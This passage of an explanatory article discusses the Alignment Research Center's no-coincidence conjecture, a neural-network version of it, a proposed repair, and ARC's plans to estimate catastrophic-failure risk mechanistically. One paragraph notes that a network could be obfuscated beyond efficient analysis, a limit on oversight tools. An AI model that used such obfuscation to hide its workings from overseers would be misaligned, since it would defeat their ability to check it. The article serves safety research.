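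The table shows the formula's results for tanh with two inputs that differ in one bit out of 100, and for ReLU with two uncorrelated inputs.

| Layers | Correlation, tanh | Correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.736 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.872 |
| 20 | 0.709 | 0.948 |
| 50 | 0.111 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.996 |

Deep ReLU networks lose the differences between inputs, much as deep circuits of random two-input gates do. Tanh networks eventually lose the similarity between similar inputs.

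The theorem relies on a perturbative approximation, which treats a network of width n as an infinitely wide one plus corrections of order 1/n. It therefore shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small. Gay and colleagues proved that the dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits of polynomial size. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge this advantage of circuits and write that a network might need exponential width to match it.

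The approximation also applies only to a limited number of inputs at a time. One step of the proof inverts a matrix with a row and a column for each input. Without constant terms in the sums, this matrix has rank at most n, so it has no inverse for more than n inputs. The theorem therefore does not cover a network's outputs on all 2ⁿ n-bit strings at once.

### Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture

Dunbar and Aaronson's Conjecture 5.1 is about neural networks that map n numbers to n numbers. Each hidden layer has n neurons, the depth is proportional to log n, the weights are random and Gaussian, and the activation function is tanh. A network has the property if no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose numbers are all negative. The requirements on V are the same as for circuits. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true, but they propose it as the "correct" analogue of ARC's.

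As worded, the conjecture is almost certainly false, because too many random networks have no input that makes every output negative. Each output has its own last-layer weights, which are as likely to be positive as negative, so any given input makes all n outputs negative with probability exactly 2^(-n). There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, the probability of having no such input would be about 1/e, or 37%, as for a circuit with zeros required on half its wires. V would have to accept all networks without such an input, so it could not reject 99% of random networks.

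With tanh, if the sums have no constant terms, negating the input negates the output, so the two outputs are completely dependent. The theorem excludes such pairs of inputs, but the conjecture includes them. There are 2^(n−1) pairs, and each has probability 2^(1−n) of containing an all-negative output, so the chance that no pair contains one is still about 37%.

A different argument does not assume independence. Flipping the signs of all the weights that lead to one output gives an equally likely network. All 2ⁿ patterns of output signs are therefore equally likely to be missing, so the probability of the property equals the average fraction of patterns that no input produces. This is at most 1% only if the 2ⁿ inputs produce at least 99% of the 2ⁿ patterns on average, which would require the network to be nearly one-to-one. Unlike a reversible circuit, which is one-to-one by construction,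 a random network has no constraint that makes it nearly so.

The actual probability is likely above 37%, because all inputs share the same last-layer weights, and some choices of these weights make all-negative outputs more likely than others do. Even if the hidden layers produced independent random values for every input, this variation could only raise the chance that no output is all-negative.

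Counting only networks without the property, as De Bona suggested for circuits, would remove the contradiction. But a property that more than a third of random networks have is not an outrageous coincidence, so there would be no reason to expect an explanation for it.

The depth also needs a more precise definition. In the wide limit, the correlation between inputs that differ in one bit falls to 1/n after about 20 ln n tanh layers, which is about 90 layers for n = 100. A network with only ln n layers would have about five, and the table gives a correlation of 0.957 at that depth.

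### A possible repair

Testing only half of the outputs fixes the count. The property is then that no input makes the first n/2 outputs all negative. The expected number of such inputs is 2^(n/2), and finding one by sampling takes about 2^(n/2) runs. With n = 100, both numbers are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. The network has twice as many free input bits as tested outputs, the same ratio as in ARC's circuits.

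If the outputs were independent, the property would have probability about e^(−2^(n/2)), which for n = 100 is about one in 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁵). V can read only finitely many digits of each weight, so the number of networks is finite. With 100 layers of 10,000 weights and 16 bits per weight, there are about 2^(1.6 × 10⁷) networks. The repaired property therefore meets Hilton's standard for circuits, which is that one would not expect even one instance to have the property by chance.

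A network can still have this property because of its structure. For example, if two of the tested outputs have opposite last-layer weights, they always have opposite signs, so they cannot both be negative. The advice can identify the two outputs, and V can check that their weights are opposite. This resembles the circuit with one negated wire, and a random network is very unlikely to contain such a pair of outputs.

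The remaining step is to show that at most 1% of random networks have the repaired property. Pairwise independence is enough to show this for circuits, but the outputs of a network of width n on different inputs may be too dependent. If two inputs have correlation ρ in the last layer, a given output is negative for both with probability ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). With ρ = 0.1, this is about 1.06 times the ¼ expected under independence. The factor compounds across outputs, so with 50 outputs, all of them are about 22 times as likely to be negative for both inputs as under independence. Correlations of this size are common at width 100 because random fluctuations are of order 1/√n.

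Wider hidden layers would reduce the fluctuations. With n³ neurons per layer, or a million for n = 100, typical correlations would be of order 0.001, and a correlation of 0.001 changes the joint probability by only about 3%. A network this wide, and deep enough to separate similar inputs, would still have polynomial size, and the argument from pairs of inputs could plausibly show that few such networks have the property. Nobody appears to have proved this, so the repair is only a suggestion for a better statement.

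### What the circuit conjecture would not establish

ARC's original conjecture doesn't imply that trained networks have explanations. The conjecture is about a single property of reversible circuits, and soundness only requires V to distinguish circuits with that property from random ones. Training makes a network's weights non-random in many ways, most of which may have little to do with its loss. Advice that compresses the weights, like the compression verifier's advice for circuits, could distinguish a trained network from random ones without explaining why its loss is low.

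To estimate the risk of a rare failure, ARC also needs an algorithm that turns the explanation into a probability, not just a yes or no answer. The conjecture provides no method for this, and it allows V to accept structured circuits that lack P.

The conjecture requires only that suitable advice exist, but for a neural network the explanation must also be possible to find. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that someone could in principle obfuscate a finished network so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its weights would reveal how it works. ARC plans to watch the training process and record structures as they form. This record would serve the same purpose as the list of rewriting steps for a disguised circuit.

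The reader who asked about memorised data doubted that explaining low loss would solve the hardest problems, which in that reader's view include recognising which outputs are catastrophic and anticipating inputs that no dataset contains. Explaining a network's performance on its training data would not by itself do either.

### The principle in ARC's work in 2026

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was no longer working on the conjecture directly, but described its belief in the conjecture as at least partly "load-bearing" for its belief in the overall research agenda. Winer's 2026 account describes where the informal principle now fits, though this is his own view and not ARC's official one.

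His account centres on the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any type of network and any desired precision, there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. A mechanistic estimator works from a description of the computation, without extrapolating from observed behaviour to unobserved behaviour. For a simple type of network, ARC has a mechanistic estimator that estimates the average output over Gaussian inputs more efficiently than running the network on random samples.

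Winer illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimates with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. If the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 20, a sampling estimate of the average score is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A mechanistic estimator that treats the scores as independent, with mean zero, assigns zero to every unchecked number, so its estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

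This estimate could be badly wrong if the scores are not independent. Following the no-coincidence principle, ARC expects such a large error to have a reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice. It expects the same when a trained network's behaviour is many standard deviations away from an estimate that works for random networks.

Winer suggests that the advice might describe another distribution, under which the trained network's weights look like a typical draw. The estimator could then treat the network as an average case of that distribution. This would address the gap between random and trained networks, but ARC doesn't yet know how to encode such structure in general or exactly how an estimator should use it.

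ARC hopes to use the improved estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, then train the network until that probability is acceptably low. This continues the work on rare risks that ARC described in 2025. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the other use ARC named that year, is mostly on hold. Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he cannot explain how it would work.
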